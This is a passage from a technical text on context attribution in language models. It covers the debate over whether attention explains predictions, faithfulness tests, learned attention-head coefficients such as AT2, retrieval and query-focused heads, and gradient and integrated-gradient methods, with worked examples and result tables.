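JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for distributions with no overlap. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found attention weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum. In the negative film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" while the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be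 responsible for the output, so a heatmap highlighting "waste" is misleading.

A small invented example shows why such weights are easy to find. Suppose a text has three words whose values of $\theta \cdot h_t$ are 2.00, 2.05 and 1.95, and whose weights are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The weighted sum is 2.00, which gives a probability of 0.881. Moving all the weight to the second word gives a sum of 2.05 and a probability of 0.886. The divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.59, but the prediction moves by only 0.005 because the recurrent encoder has made the hidden states so similar.

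### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to this argument because the component that computes the attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and chosen new ones separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights.

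The other objection was that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. A binary classifier reduces an IMDB review, on average 179 words long, to a single number, and many different weightings of those words will give the same number. Jain and Wallace had conceded in their paper that several explanations might be valid, but held that a model should then highlight all of them.

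Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing. They focused their reply on dependence and uniqueness, and proposed four tests.

"Attention is not not Explanation" retrained an LSTM with equal attention weights to test whether each task needed attention. On two news datasets, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as a perfect score) fell by less than 0.01. The paper dropped these datasets, arguing that a model's insensitivity to the weights means little if the model doesn't need them. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

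"Attention is not not Explanation" reports training the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention normally varies. The weights stayed similar on SST, a set of single sentences labelled by sentiment, but varied widely on records of patients without diabetes. This makes the adversarial weights for those records less remarkable.

One test was to give the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word independently of its neighbours. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too.

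**A trained adversary.** They trained a second LSTM to match the first one's predictions while attending differently. For each text its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model, TVD is the distance between their predictions, KL is a measure of how far their attention weights diverge, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that divergence. One set of parameters had to work for every text, which gave the adversary much less freedom than a separate search for each text.

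The adversaries matched the original models' F1 scores with average attention divergences of 0.41 to 0.51. On IMDB, an adversary with a divergence of 0.691, almost the maximum, still scored 0.885, compared with 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes records, near-maximal divergence lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.643. Trained models with very different attention therefore exist for some tasks, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that this should worry anyone who uses attention to find the one true explanation.

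The adversaries' weights were much less useful as guides for the simpler network, as its F1 scores show:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

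On SST and IMDB, the adversary's weights performed worse than equal weights. They did well on the anemia records, but those records contain a few highly indicative words, and the adversary's attention there stayed closer to the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain real information about which words matter. However, a word can be useful for the task even if the LSTM didn't rely on it, so the test supports a weaker claim than that attention faithfully explains the LSTM's output.

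Tutek and Šnajder also questioned the trained adversary. It learns to copy the original model's predictions, including the mistakes, which probably leads it to use the same patterns in the data and so to produce similar attention. If they are right, the experiment understates how many alternative attention distributions exist.

A later definition of faithfulness includes a more general form of the objection to detached weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of a given set of interventions and training has prepared the model for the altered states those interventions create. Shuffled and adversarial weights fail the training condition. Deleting a document from a prompt probably comes closer to meeting it, because language models train on texts with very varied content.

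### Whether people find it convincing

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. An explanation can be plausible even if other explanations exist, but only human judges can establish plausibility, and Jain and Wallace had not used any.

Vashishth and colleagues showed annotators the three highest-weighted words in 100 examples with the original attention weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and asked whether the words were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, the annotators said yes in 84 per cent of the original examples and 12 per cent of the shuffled ones, yet the model still classified 84 per cent of the shuffled examples correctly. For questions about short synthetic stories, the share judged relevant fell from 98.5 to 22 per cent, and correct answers fell from 98 to 24 per cent. Annotators usually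 judged the words with the highest original weights relevant in both tasks, but the model's success depended on those weights only in question answering.

Later work found no link between plausibility and faithfulness in language models. *ICE* (2026) measured plausibility by how well attributions matched the words that people had marked as reasons, and compared this with the attributions' performance in a faithfulness test. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary between tasks and models.

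Training can make attention both more plausible and more faithful. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) studied a model that predicts one person's or group's attitude towards another. They measured faithfulness by ranking words by attention and counting how many came before the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Ordinary attention did poorly, but training it to match words that people had marked made it more faithful and also improved the model's predictions. Very few words decide the label in this task, which makes it easier for the words the model relies on to match the ones people mark.

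### The direction of an effect

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a passage that made the output more likely from one that made it less likely. If the footbridge prompt also contained the sentence "The bridge will stay shut until July 2019," the model might attend to it strongly while still answering "May 2019". Ablation would give the sentence a negative score, but its attention score would make it look as if it supported the answer.

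Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. Their test takes the input feature $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes it and calculates the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

A violation occurs when the score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. For attention, this means that removing the highest-weighted feature made the model more confident. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature: deleting it, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a blank.

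They tested nine datasets with LSTMs, other networks with an attention layer, and two transformers that answer questions about images. These are some of the average violation rates:

| Score | Networks with an attention layer | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention × its gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |
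| Attention × its gradient, combined over layers | – | 0.212 |

In the transformers, attention was barely better than random scores at getting the direction right. Gradients also lost much of their advantage, unless the score combined them with attention. *ICE* provides similar evidence. It classes the results of nearly a third of its English deletion tests as anti-faithful, and most of these tests involved gradients. The advantage that gradients had in the 2019 experiments therefore cannot be assumed to hold for newer models.

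The lack of negative values explains only part of attention's failure. On Yelp reviews, multiplying each weight by the absolute value of its gradient reduced violations from 31 to 15 per cent. These scores still had no negative values, so attention alone had also identified the wrong feature. Adding the gradient's sign reduced violations to 2 per cent.

The test is itself limited because it checks only one feature for each input and counts a tiny effect in the wrong direction as heavily as a large one. When passages are redundant, the change in confidence may be so small that its sign is mostly noise. For the transformers, the plain attention score used only the last layer, so the 45 per cent rate does not directly apply to attention averaged over all layers.

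### From classifiers to generated answers

Jain and Wallace left out tasks that generate text because they believed people care more about explanations for classification than for translation. Serrano and Smith warned that their own findings might not hold for models with several attention heads or self-attention (where positions in a text attend to one another), both of which current language models have.

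The number of possible outputs also matters. Many different attention weights can produce the same yes-or-no prediction, but a language model chooses among thousands of tokens at each step. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that answering questions about CNN news articles was the most open-ended task in the original experiments, and that its predictions were hard to preserve when the weights were shuffled. Answering from supplied documents is more like this task than like classifying film reviews. Serrano and Smith observed that a changed decision is also a poor measure for generated text, because almost any change might alter the next word. Measuring the log-probability of a fixed target avoids this problem.

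A transformer also has no single set of attention weights to examine. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it computes 672 attention distributions for every token it generates. No part of the model uses the average of these distributions, so researchers cannot shuffle the average and observe the result. They can only change the underlying heads. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in successive layers of BERT and a translation transformer, performance fell substantially, even for classifying single texts. The insensitivity that Jain and Wallace found in LSTMs is therefore not a general property of attention. But shuffling whole layers disrupts most of what a transformer does, so the drop in performance is weak evidence about whether any particular weight marks an important source.

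In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried a gentler change on small language models. They raised the matching scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head, which increased the average attention to those tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions by GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B hardly changed. OPT-1.3B showed gains and losses that roughly cancelled out, and Llama-3.2-3B showed early signs of harm. In separate experiments, inserting commas at clause boundaries improved predictions, so these tokens do affect the output. Dangal and Shakya attribute the effect to what the tokens' hidden states contain rather than to how much attention they receive. The evidence is limited because they used only two random seeds for each Llama model and did not confirm that attention increased at the longer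 distances where they found no benefit. They also did not test redirecting attention to passages containing an answer.

Transformers mix information between words as LSTMs do, which harms context attribution. Residual connections reduce this problem by helping to preserve each token's identity, which is why Tutek and Šnajder added them to LSTMs. Scoring whole sentences also removes the problem of mixing within a sentence, but not between sentences. The poor agreement between attention and importance found in 2019 came from models with one final set of attention weights, so it does not show whether a combination of hundreds of heads, weighted by coefficients learned from ablations, can predict importance much better.

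## Learning how much weight to give each attention head

Two studies from 2024 found that individual attention heads do very different things. One identified heads that copy text from the context, and the other used the weights of individual heads to detect statements that the context doesn't support. Their results suggested that a weighted combination of heads might predict the effects of ablation where a plain average fails.

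### Heads that copy from the context

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for copying heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. This test hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. A head copies a token if, at the moment the model writes that token, the head's highest weight falls on the same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies in this way:

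$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

In about 600 tests on each model, with contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, only about 3 to 6 per cent of attention heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head. Between 45 and 73 per cent scored zero. The tests covered the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families.

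Masking experiments showed that the models depend on these heads. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 strongest, about 5 per cent of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads did much less damage. In one test, the needle was a sentence advising visitors to San Francisco to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the model had to repeat this advice. Without its retrieval heads, the model wrote a fluent sentence recommending the beach, which had no basis in the text.

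Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on a more realistic task, in which Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions about news articles too recent to have been in its training data. Its F1 score fell by up to 23.1 per cent. Masking had little effect on three other benchmarks, where the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Wu and colleagues presume that the model drew those answers from knowledge stored in its weights.

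The retrieval score counts only copying, however. In the footbridge example, a model could infer "May 2019" from the walker's blog, which says that by early June the bridge had been open for a month. The word "May" doesn't occur in that sentence, so a head that attended to it would get no credit. The scores also differ between model families. Heads' scores had a correlation above 0.8 between a base model and versions of it with further training, but below 0.1 between families, so a list of useful heads for Llama can't be used for Phi.

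### Heads that signal unsupported statements

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, looked for statements that a model makes without support from its context. For each head and each generated token, they calculated a lookback ratio:

$$LR^{(l,h)} = \frac{A^{(l,h)}_{\text{context}}}{A^{(l,h)}_{\text{context}} + A^{(l,h)}_{\text{new}}}$$

where $A_{\text{context}}$ is the average weight on a token of the context and $A_{\text{new}}$ is the average weight on a token of the answer so far. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each stretch of text yields 1,024 ratios. A linear classifier learned a coefficient for each one. GPT-4o supplied the labels by marking unsupported passages in the model's summaries and answers, and its judgements agreed with those of human annotators in 97 per cent of a sample of 70 summaries.

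They evaluated the classifier with AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random supported passage above a random unsupported one, where chance gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.853 on summaries after training on question answering, and 0.820 on question answering after training on summaries. A classifier that used all the numbers in the model's 28th layer scored 0.836 and 0.847 on the same two tests, so the attention ratios kept most of the information relevant to this task.

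That information was spread over many heads. The score on summaries fell from 0.853 to 0.712 with only the 10 heads whose coefficients were largest in absolute value, and to 0.828 with the top 100. Heads with positive and negative coefficients were both necessary, as the 100 most positive scored 0.754 on their own and the 100 most negative scored 0.744. A negative coefficient means that a statement is more likely to have support when the head attends less to the context and more to the answer so far. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that such heads keep the answer consistent with itself.

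The lookback ratio treats the context as one block, so it can't identify which passage a statement is based on. Its labels also show whether the context supports a statement, rather than whether the context influenced it. Still, it suggests that keeping only a few heads would lose information. Giving every head its own positive or negative coefficient avoids that loss.

### AT2 step by step

Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied this idea to context attribution in AT2 (Attribution with Attention). AT2 learns one coefficient for each head, and the same coefficients apply to any text the model processes. ContextCite's results apply only to a single response because it learns a coefficient for each source instead.

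1. For each source $s$ and each head, add up the attention from the target to the source's tokens and average over the target's tokens. This gives one feature per head, $a^{(l,h)}(s)$.
2. Multiply each feature by a head coefficient $\theta_{l,h}$ and add the results to get the source's score:

$$\tau_\theta(s) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{l,h}\, a^{(l,h)}(s)$$

3. For each training example, draw 32 random ablations, in which each source stays with probability one half. An attention mask stops every head in every layer from reading the removed sources.
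4. Measure the target's probability $f(v)$ under each ablation $v$ and apply the logit transform to get $g(v)$.
5. For each ablation, add up the scores of the remaining sources. Adjust the coefficients so that these sums follow the measured logits as closely as possible.

The training loss is the negative of the Pearson correlation between sums and logits, averaged over the $n$ training examples:

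$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}_j\Big( \tau_\theta^{(i)} \cdot v_j,\; g^{(i)}(v_j) \Big)$$

where $j$ runs over the ablations of example $i$. The Pearson correlation is 1 when one quantity rises in exact proportion to changes in the other.

Training starts with equal coefficients, so AT2 is initially identical to averaged attention, and adjusts them over 1,000 steps. Each step uses a batch of 512 examples, with a random sentence from each response as the target. Learning the 1,024 coefficients for a model such as Llama-3.1-8B takes 64,000 ablations across 2,000 training examples, which need to be run only once.

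In the footbridge example, training would have to show that head A is useful and head B is not. The table compares equal coefficients with coefficients of 1 for head A and 0 for head B.

| Condition | Measured logit | Summed scores, equal coefficients | Summed scores, coefficients 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all sentences kept | 1.386 | 0.685 | 0.67 |
| s1 removed | −1.386 | 0.410 | 0.17 |
| s2 removed | 1.266 | 0.360 | 0.62 |
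| s3 removed | 1.099 | 0.600 | 0.55 |
| Pearson correlation with the logits | | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| LDS | | 0.4 | 1 |

With coefficients of 1 for head A and 0 for head B, the council notice (s1) scores 0.50, the blog (s3) 0.12 and the newsletter (s2) 0.05, which matches the order of the measured drops. These coefficients are close to optimal, since minimising the loss on the four conditions gives head B a coefficient of −0.005 for every 1 given to head A. In real training, the same coefficients are fitted to thousands of different texts, so a head whose attention happens to match the measured drops for one text gains little weight.

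AT2's coefficients can be negative, so it can give a source a negative score, which plain attention cannot do. If a head attended mainly to passages that contradict the answer, training would tend to give that head a negative coefficient.

Multiplying every coefficient by ten leaves the correlation loss unchanged, so the scores have no fixed unit. Two passages behind different answers can both score 0.3 yet correspond to different drops in probability.

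### How well the learned coefficients predict ablation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of several datasets. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles from CNN/DailyMail and answered questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, answered questions that required reasoning about a text or giving an opinion on world affairs. The sources for that model included its own written reasoning.

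AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and a gradient baseline on both the top-5 drop and the LDS. The gradient baseline summed the absolute values of the target's gradients with respect to each source's token embeddings. A stronger comparison was a separate surrogate model fitted to each response, as in ContextCite, using 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations. AT2 performed about as well as these surrogates did with many ablations, although it used no ablations of the response being attributed. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, on which averaged attention did poorly.

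The LDS closely resembles AT2's training objective, since both compare summed scores with the measured effects of random ablations. A good LDS on new examples therefore mainly shows that the coefficients generalise. The top-5 drop is a more independent test because it removes the highest-scoring sources together, which happens only by chance during training.

One example suggests how AT2 can match a method that tests each response directly. Phi-3.5-mini was given many short articles about magazines and asked whether *Right On!* or *Castle of Frankenstein* closed first. When each token was treated as a separate source, AT2's high scores were in the sentence introducing *Right On!*, while the surrogate model with 256 ablations spread high scores over articles about many other magazines. The surrogate model's scores are probably noisy because it has only 256 measurements to score so many tokens,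 whereas AT2 learns from 64,000 measurements on other texts.

AT2 performed similarly whether it learned its coefficients from the task at hand or from Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions with accompanying texts. Although training always used single tokens as sources, the coefficients also worked for whole sentences. Users may therefore be able to skip training and use the learned coefficients that come with Cohen-Wang's *AT2* software package, which cover several popular models, including Phi-4-mini.

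The coefficients followed no common pattern across models. The largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were mostly in the middle layers, while those for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B were spread more evenly. This agrees with the finding that retrieval heads differ between families. The high correlation within families suggests that coefficients learned for a base model might also suit its fine-tuned versions, but AT2's published tests don't include that case.

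### Removing passages the model doesn't need

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten the context. Each HotpotQA question requires information from two passages, and most of the others supplied with it are distractors. Models answer considerably better when they see only the two relevant passages. They scored all the passages the model had been given for its first answer, kept the few with the highest scores and asked the model to answer again.

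On 4,000 questions, this raised the F1 score of the answers. AT2's scores raised it more than averaged attention or a surrogate model with 32 ablations did. The comparison slightly favors AT2, which had learned its coefficients from HotpotQA's training questions. The improvement also depends on the first answer having drawn on the right passages, because an accurate attribution would keep a distractor that had misled the model.

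### What attention features leave out

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention weights reflect only the first-order effects of removing a source and miss interactions between sources. Suppose the council notice gave the date as "4 May" and a heading above it gave the year. The model might add the year to its representation of the notice, then attend only to the notice when it writes "May 2019". Removing the heading would change the answer, but the heading's features would all be close to zero, so no choice of coefficients could raise its score.

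Redundant passages cause a related difficulty, because AT2 predicts the effect of every ablation from the attention weights of a single run with the full context. If two copies of the notice share the model's attention, removing one may shift attention to the other, and the weights from the original run don't capture that shift.

The model also computes attention before it chooses a token. In an example from the same work, a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, then writes "cat". It would probably have attended to passages relevant to both words, so some passages could score high because of "dog", which it didn't write. In the footbridge case, a model that nearly answered "April" would attend to the newsletter even if it finally wrote something else.

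### Coefficients for image regions

The most detailed published figures for learned head coefficients come from models that read images. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to four models that reason at length about a picture, such as a chart or a geometry diagram. The sources are 16 to 128 regions of the image, which a separate vision model, DINOv3, forms by grouping neighbouring patches with similar content, so each region tends to cover an object or a block of text.

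The rest of the procedure follows AT2 with small changes. The feature for each head is the average attention to a region's patches instead of the sum. The quantity to predict is the drop in the target's log-probability, and the target is usually one step of the model's reasoning. Training again used about 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each. These are the average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task:

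| Score | LDS | Top-5 drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Gradient with respect to pixels | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Relevance propagation passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer, and token activation maps use the model's intermediate values. The learned coefficients matched these slower methods and did far better than averaging. Results were similar for the other three models, which each had an average LDS of 0.70 and an average top-5 drop between 0.98 and 1.02.

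Random scores had an LDS of 0.31, although they should score near zero. One likely reason is that the scores were all positive. When more regions remain visible, any sum of positive scores is larger, and the original text is usually more probable. This correlation would raise the LDS even if the scores didn't identify which regions matter. The top-5 drop avoids this problem because it removes the same number of regions for every method, and it showed a wider gap between averaged attention and learned coefficients.

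Coefficients transferred less well between tasks than in the text experiments. On Qwen3-VL, they had an LDS of 0.70 to 0.74 when trained and tested on the same kind of task, and 0.53 to 0.65 when tested on a different kind, which was still above averaged attention. Training on a mixture of all five kinds brought the average back up to 0.72. The general version of AT2 may have done so well because its training set, Dolly 15k, mixes summarising, extracting information and answering questions.

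Kang and colleagues also tested two assumptions behind AT2's design. Replacing the linear combination with a deeper neural network did not improve accuracy, so the method is probably limited by the attention features rather than by how it combines them. Training on 1,000 examples was enough to reach more than 90 per cent of the best LDS.

### Selecting heads by relevance

Head coefficients learned from ablation require many runs of the model. Choosing heads with labelled documents takes far fewer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, gave the model a question together with a collection of documents, some of which annotators had marked as relevant. They scored each head by its attention from the question to the relevant documents:

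$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d} a_{i,j}^{(h)}$$

where $q$ is the question and $D^*$ is the set of relevant documents. They averaged this score over 70 to 128 examples and kept the best 1 to 2 per cent of heads, 16 in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. To rank new passages, the method averages the attention of these heads and subtracts the score that each passage gets when the question is just "N/A". The subtraction removes attention that a passage attracts whatever the question is.

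Zhang and colleagues compared methods of choosing heads on LongMemEval, a set of questions about very long chat histories. The table gives the percentage of relevant passages that each method recovered.

| Heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Retrieval heads, chosen by copying | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused heads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Sixteen good heads therefore found relevant passages more reliably than all the heads together. The choice of heads was also stable. In three selections from separate sets of 128 questions, any two lists of the top 64 heads shared at least 50. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the 32 best query-focused heads were also among the 32 best copying heads. Masking the query-focused heads made that model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the copying heads did much less harm, even though they had been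 chosen using that test.

These results make query-focused heads a good search tool, but they have two weaknesses as attribution scores. The attention comes from the question, before the model has written anything, so every sentence of the answer would get the same ranking of passages. The selection also favours heads that attend to relevant documents, whether or not the model uses those documents. Suppose that annotators marked all three footbridge sentences as relevant and that the attention weights from the question were the same as those from the answer. Head A would score 0.67 and head B 0.70, so the procedure would rank head B higher even though the sentence it attends to most hardly affected the answer.

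The masking experiment doesn't remove this objection. It shows that the model needs these heads to find information, but not that the passage they attend to most is the one that shaped a given statement.

### Learning from the words people mark

Coefficients can also be learned from people's explanations. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network called ExpNet to predict which words a person would mark as the reason for a classification. ExpNet works with BERT, which places a special token at the start of the text and bases its classification on that token's final vector. For each word, ExpNet takes the attention in both directions between the word and the special token from each of the last layer's 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units combines these 24 features into a score between 0 and 1.

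Mihaila used three tasks: detecting hate speech, judging the sentiment of film reviews and finding ungrammatical sentences. People marked the words in the hate-speech data. For the other two tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training examples and people marked the test examples. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third without further training. Its F1 scores against the human markings were 0.473 for hate speech, 0.398 for sentiment and 0.468 for grammar, compared with 0.396, 0.350 and 0.356 for the best established method on each task.

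Mihaila defends human markings as the standard by arguing that deleting words produces unnatural text, on which a model's behaviour may mean little. That is a fair criticism of ablation, but agreement with people measures only how plausible an explanation is. ExpNet also learned only from examples that BERT had classified correctly, where the model's reasons are most likely to match a person's. Someone investigating a wrong answer needs to know when the model relied on something no person would mark, and this training gives ExpNet no examples of that.

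The F1 comparison is also flawed, because ExpNet decides how many words to mark, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number for each task. For grammar, that number was 15, and many of the test sentences were evidently not much longer. Last-layer attention, for example, found every word people had marked, but only 21 per cent of the words it selected were correct. Random marking scored 0.387 on this task, higher than any of the established methods. When Mihaila compared rankings with AUROC, which doesn't require a fixed number of words, ExpNet came first only on sentiment. On grammar and hate speech, some gradient-based methods ranked the words slightly better.

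## Gradients and integrated gradients

Attention weights show how much each head draws on each token, while a gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a token through all the heads and feed-forward blocks. Here the output is the log-probability of the target, $f = \log p(y \mid C, Q)$, and $x_i$ is the embedding of one context token, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The gradient $g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f$ is a list of the same length, and each entry gives the rate at which $f$ changes when the matching entry of the embedding increases slightly and everything else is held fixed.

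An attribution score has to be a single number, and gradient saliency methods differ in how they get one from the list:

| Score | Calculation | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | add up the absolute values of the entries of $g_i$ | never negative |
| L2 norm | take the square root of the sum of their squares | never negative |
| Input-times-gradient | multiply each entry of $g_i$ by the matching entry of $x_i$ and add up the products | positive or negative |

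The norms measure sensitivity without regard to direction. Input-times-gradient estimates the effect of ablating an embedding by replacing it with zeros. A small change $\Delta$ in the embedding changes $f$ by about $g_i \cdot \Delta$. Ablation is the change $\Delta = -x_i$, so $f$ should fall by about $g_i \cdot x_i$. The estimate is exact if the slope stays the same all the way to zero.

Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with (2, 1) for "May" in the council notice and (1, 2) for "April" in the contractor's newsletter, and suppose the gradient at both words was (0.3, −0.4). The gradient's L1 norm is 0.7 and its L2 norm is 0.5 at both words, so neither norm distinguishes them. Input-times-gradient gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for "May" and 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 for "April", and the signs show that "May" favoured the answer and "April" counted against it. Some software takes a norm of the products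 instead of their sum, which discards the sign.

### From tokens to sentences and passages

A sentence's score is usually the sum of its tokens' scores, and a passage's score is the sum of its sentences' scores. For input-times-gradient, the sum estimates the effect of zeroing all those tokens' embeddings together. However, large scores of opposite sign can cancel. A sentence whose tokens score 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1 gets a total of 0.2, less than a sentence with three tokens at 0.1 each.

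Gradient norms are never negative, so summing them over a sentence's tokens favours long sentences, as summing attention weights does. The gradient baseline that AT2 outperformed used this kind of sum.

The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one backward pass gives the gradient for the whole sentence. But if the gradients for two answer tokens point in opposite directions at a context embedding, they partly cancel before the norm is taken. Scoring each answer token separately avoids this but requires a backward pass for each one.

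### Saturation

A gradient describes the slope at one point, which can be misleading if the function has levelled off there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so input-times-gradient is also 0, even though the output is 1 only because the input moved away from zero.

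Repeated information can saturate a model in the same way. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for two copies of the council notice, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let $f = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. Either copy alone brings $f$ to 1. When both are present, the gradient and the leave-one-out score are zero for each copy.

The softmax at the end of a language model adds a milder form of saturation. The derivative of the target token's log-probability with respect to its logit, the model's raw score for that token, is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This is 0.2 when $p = 0.80$ and 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. Gradients therefore tend to be smaller for confident answers, which makes scores hard to compare between answers. Taking the gradient of the logit instead removes this effect, but not the flat regions deeper in the network.

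### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was to add up the slopes along the way from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the real input. Call the baseline $x'$ and the real input $x$. The straight line between them consists of the points $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output $F$ changes along this line at the rate

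$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $i$ now runs over the individual entries of the input. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the total change on the left and one term for each entry on the right:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \text{IG}_i, \qquad \text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

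The terms $\text{IG}_i$ are the integrated gradients, and a word's score is their sum over the entries of its embedding. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline. This property, given by the equation on the left, is called completeness.

In the example with one input, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Each of the two copies of the council notice scores 0.5. Integrated gradients can therefore divide credit between redundant sources that leave-one-out ablation would score at zero.

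In practice, a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral, and each point needs a forward and a backward pass. In the one-input example, 5 points give a score of 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, $m$ is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They traced each German word in the translation back to the English input and found, for instance, that "morgen" depended mostly on "morning".

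### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with axioms because they distrusted experiments. When removing the highest-scoring pixels of an image barely changes the output, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data. They could find no experiment that separated these possibilities, so they listed properties that any attribution should have:

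- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a score other than zero. A feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Completeness, as above.
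- Symmetry: two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values get equal scores.

Plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom, as the saturated example shows. Layer-wise relevance propagation fails implementation invariance. Methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy the axioms other than symmetry. Among single paths, only the straight line always satisfies symmetry too.

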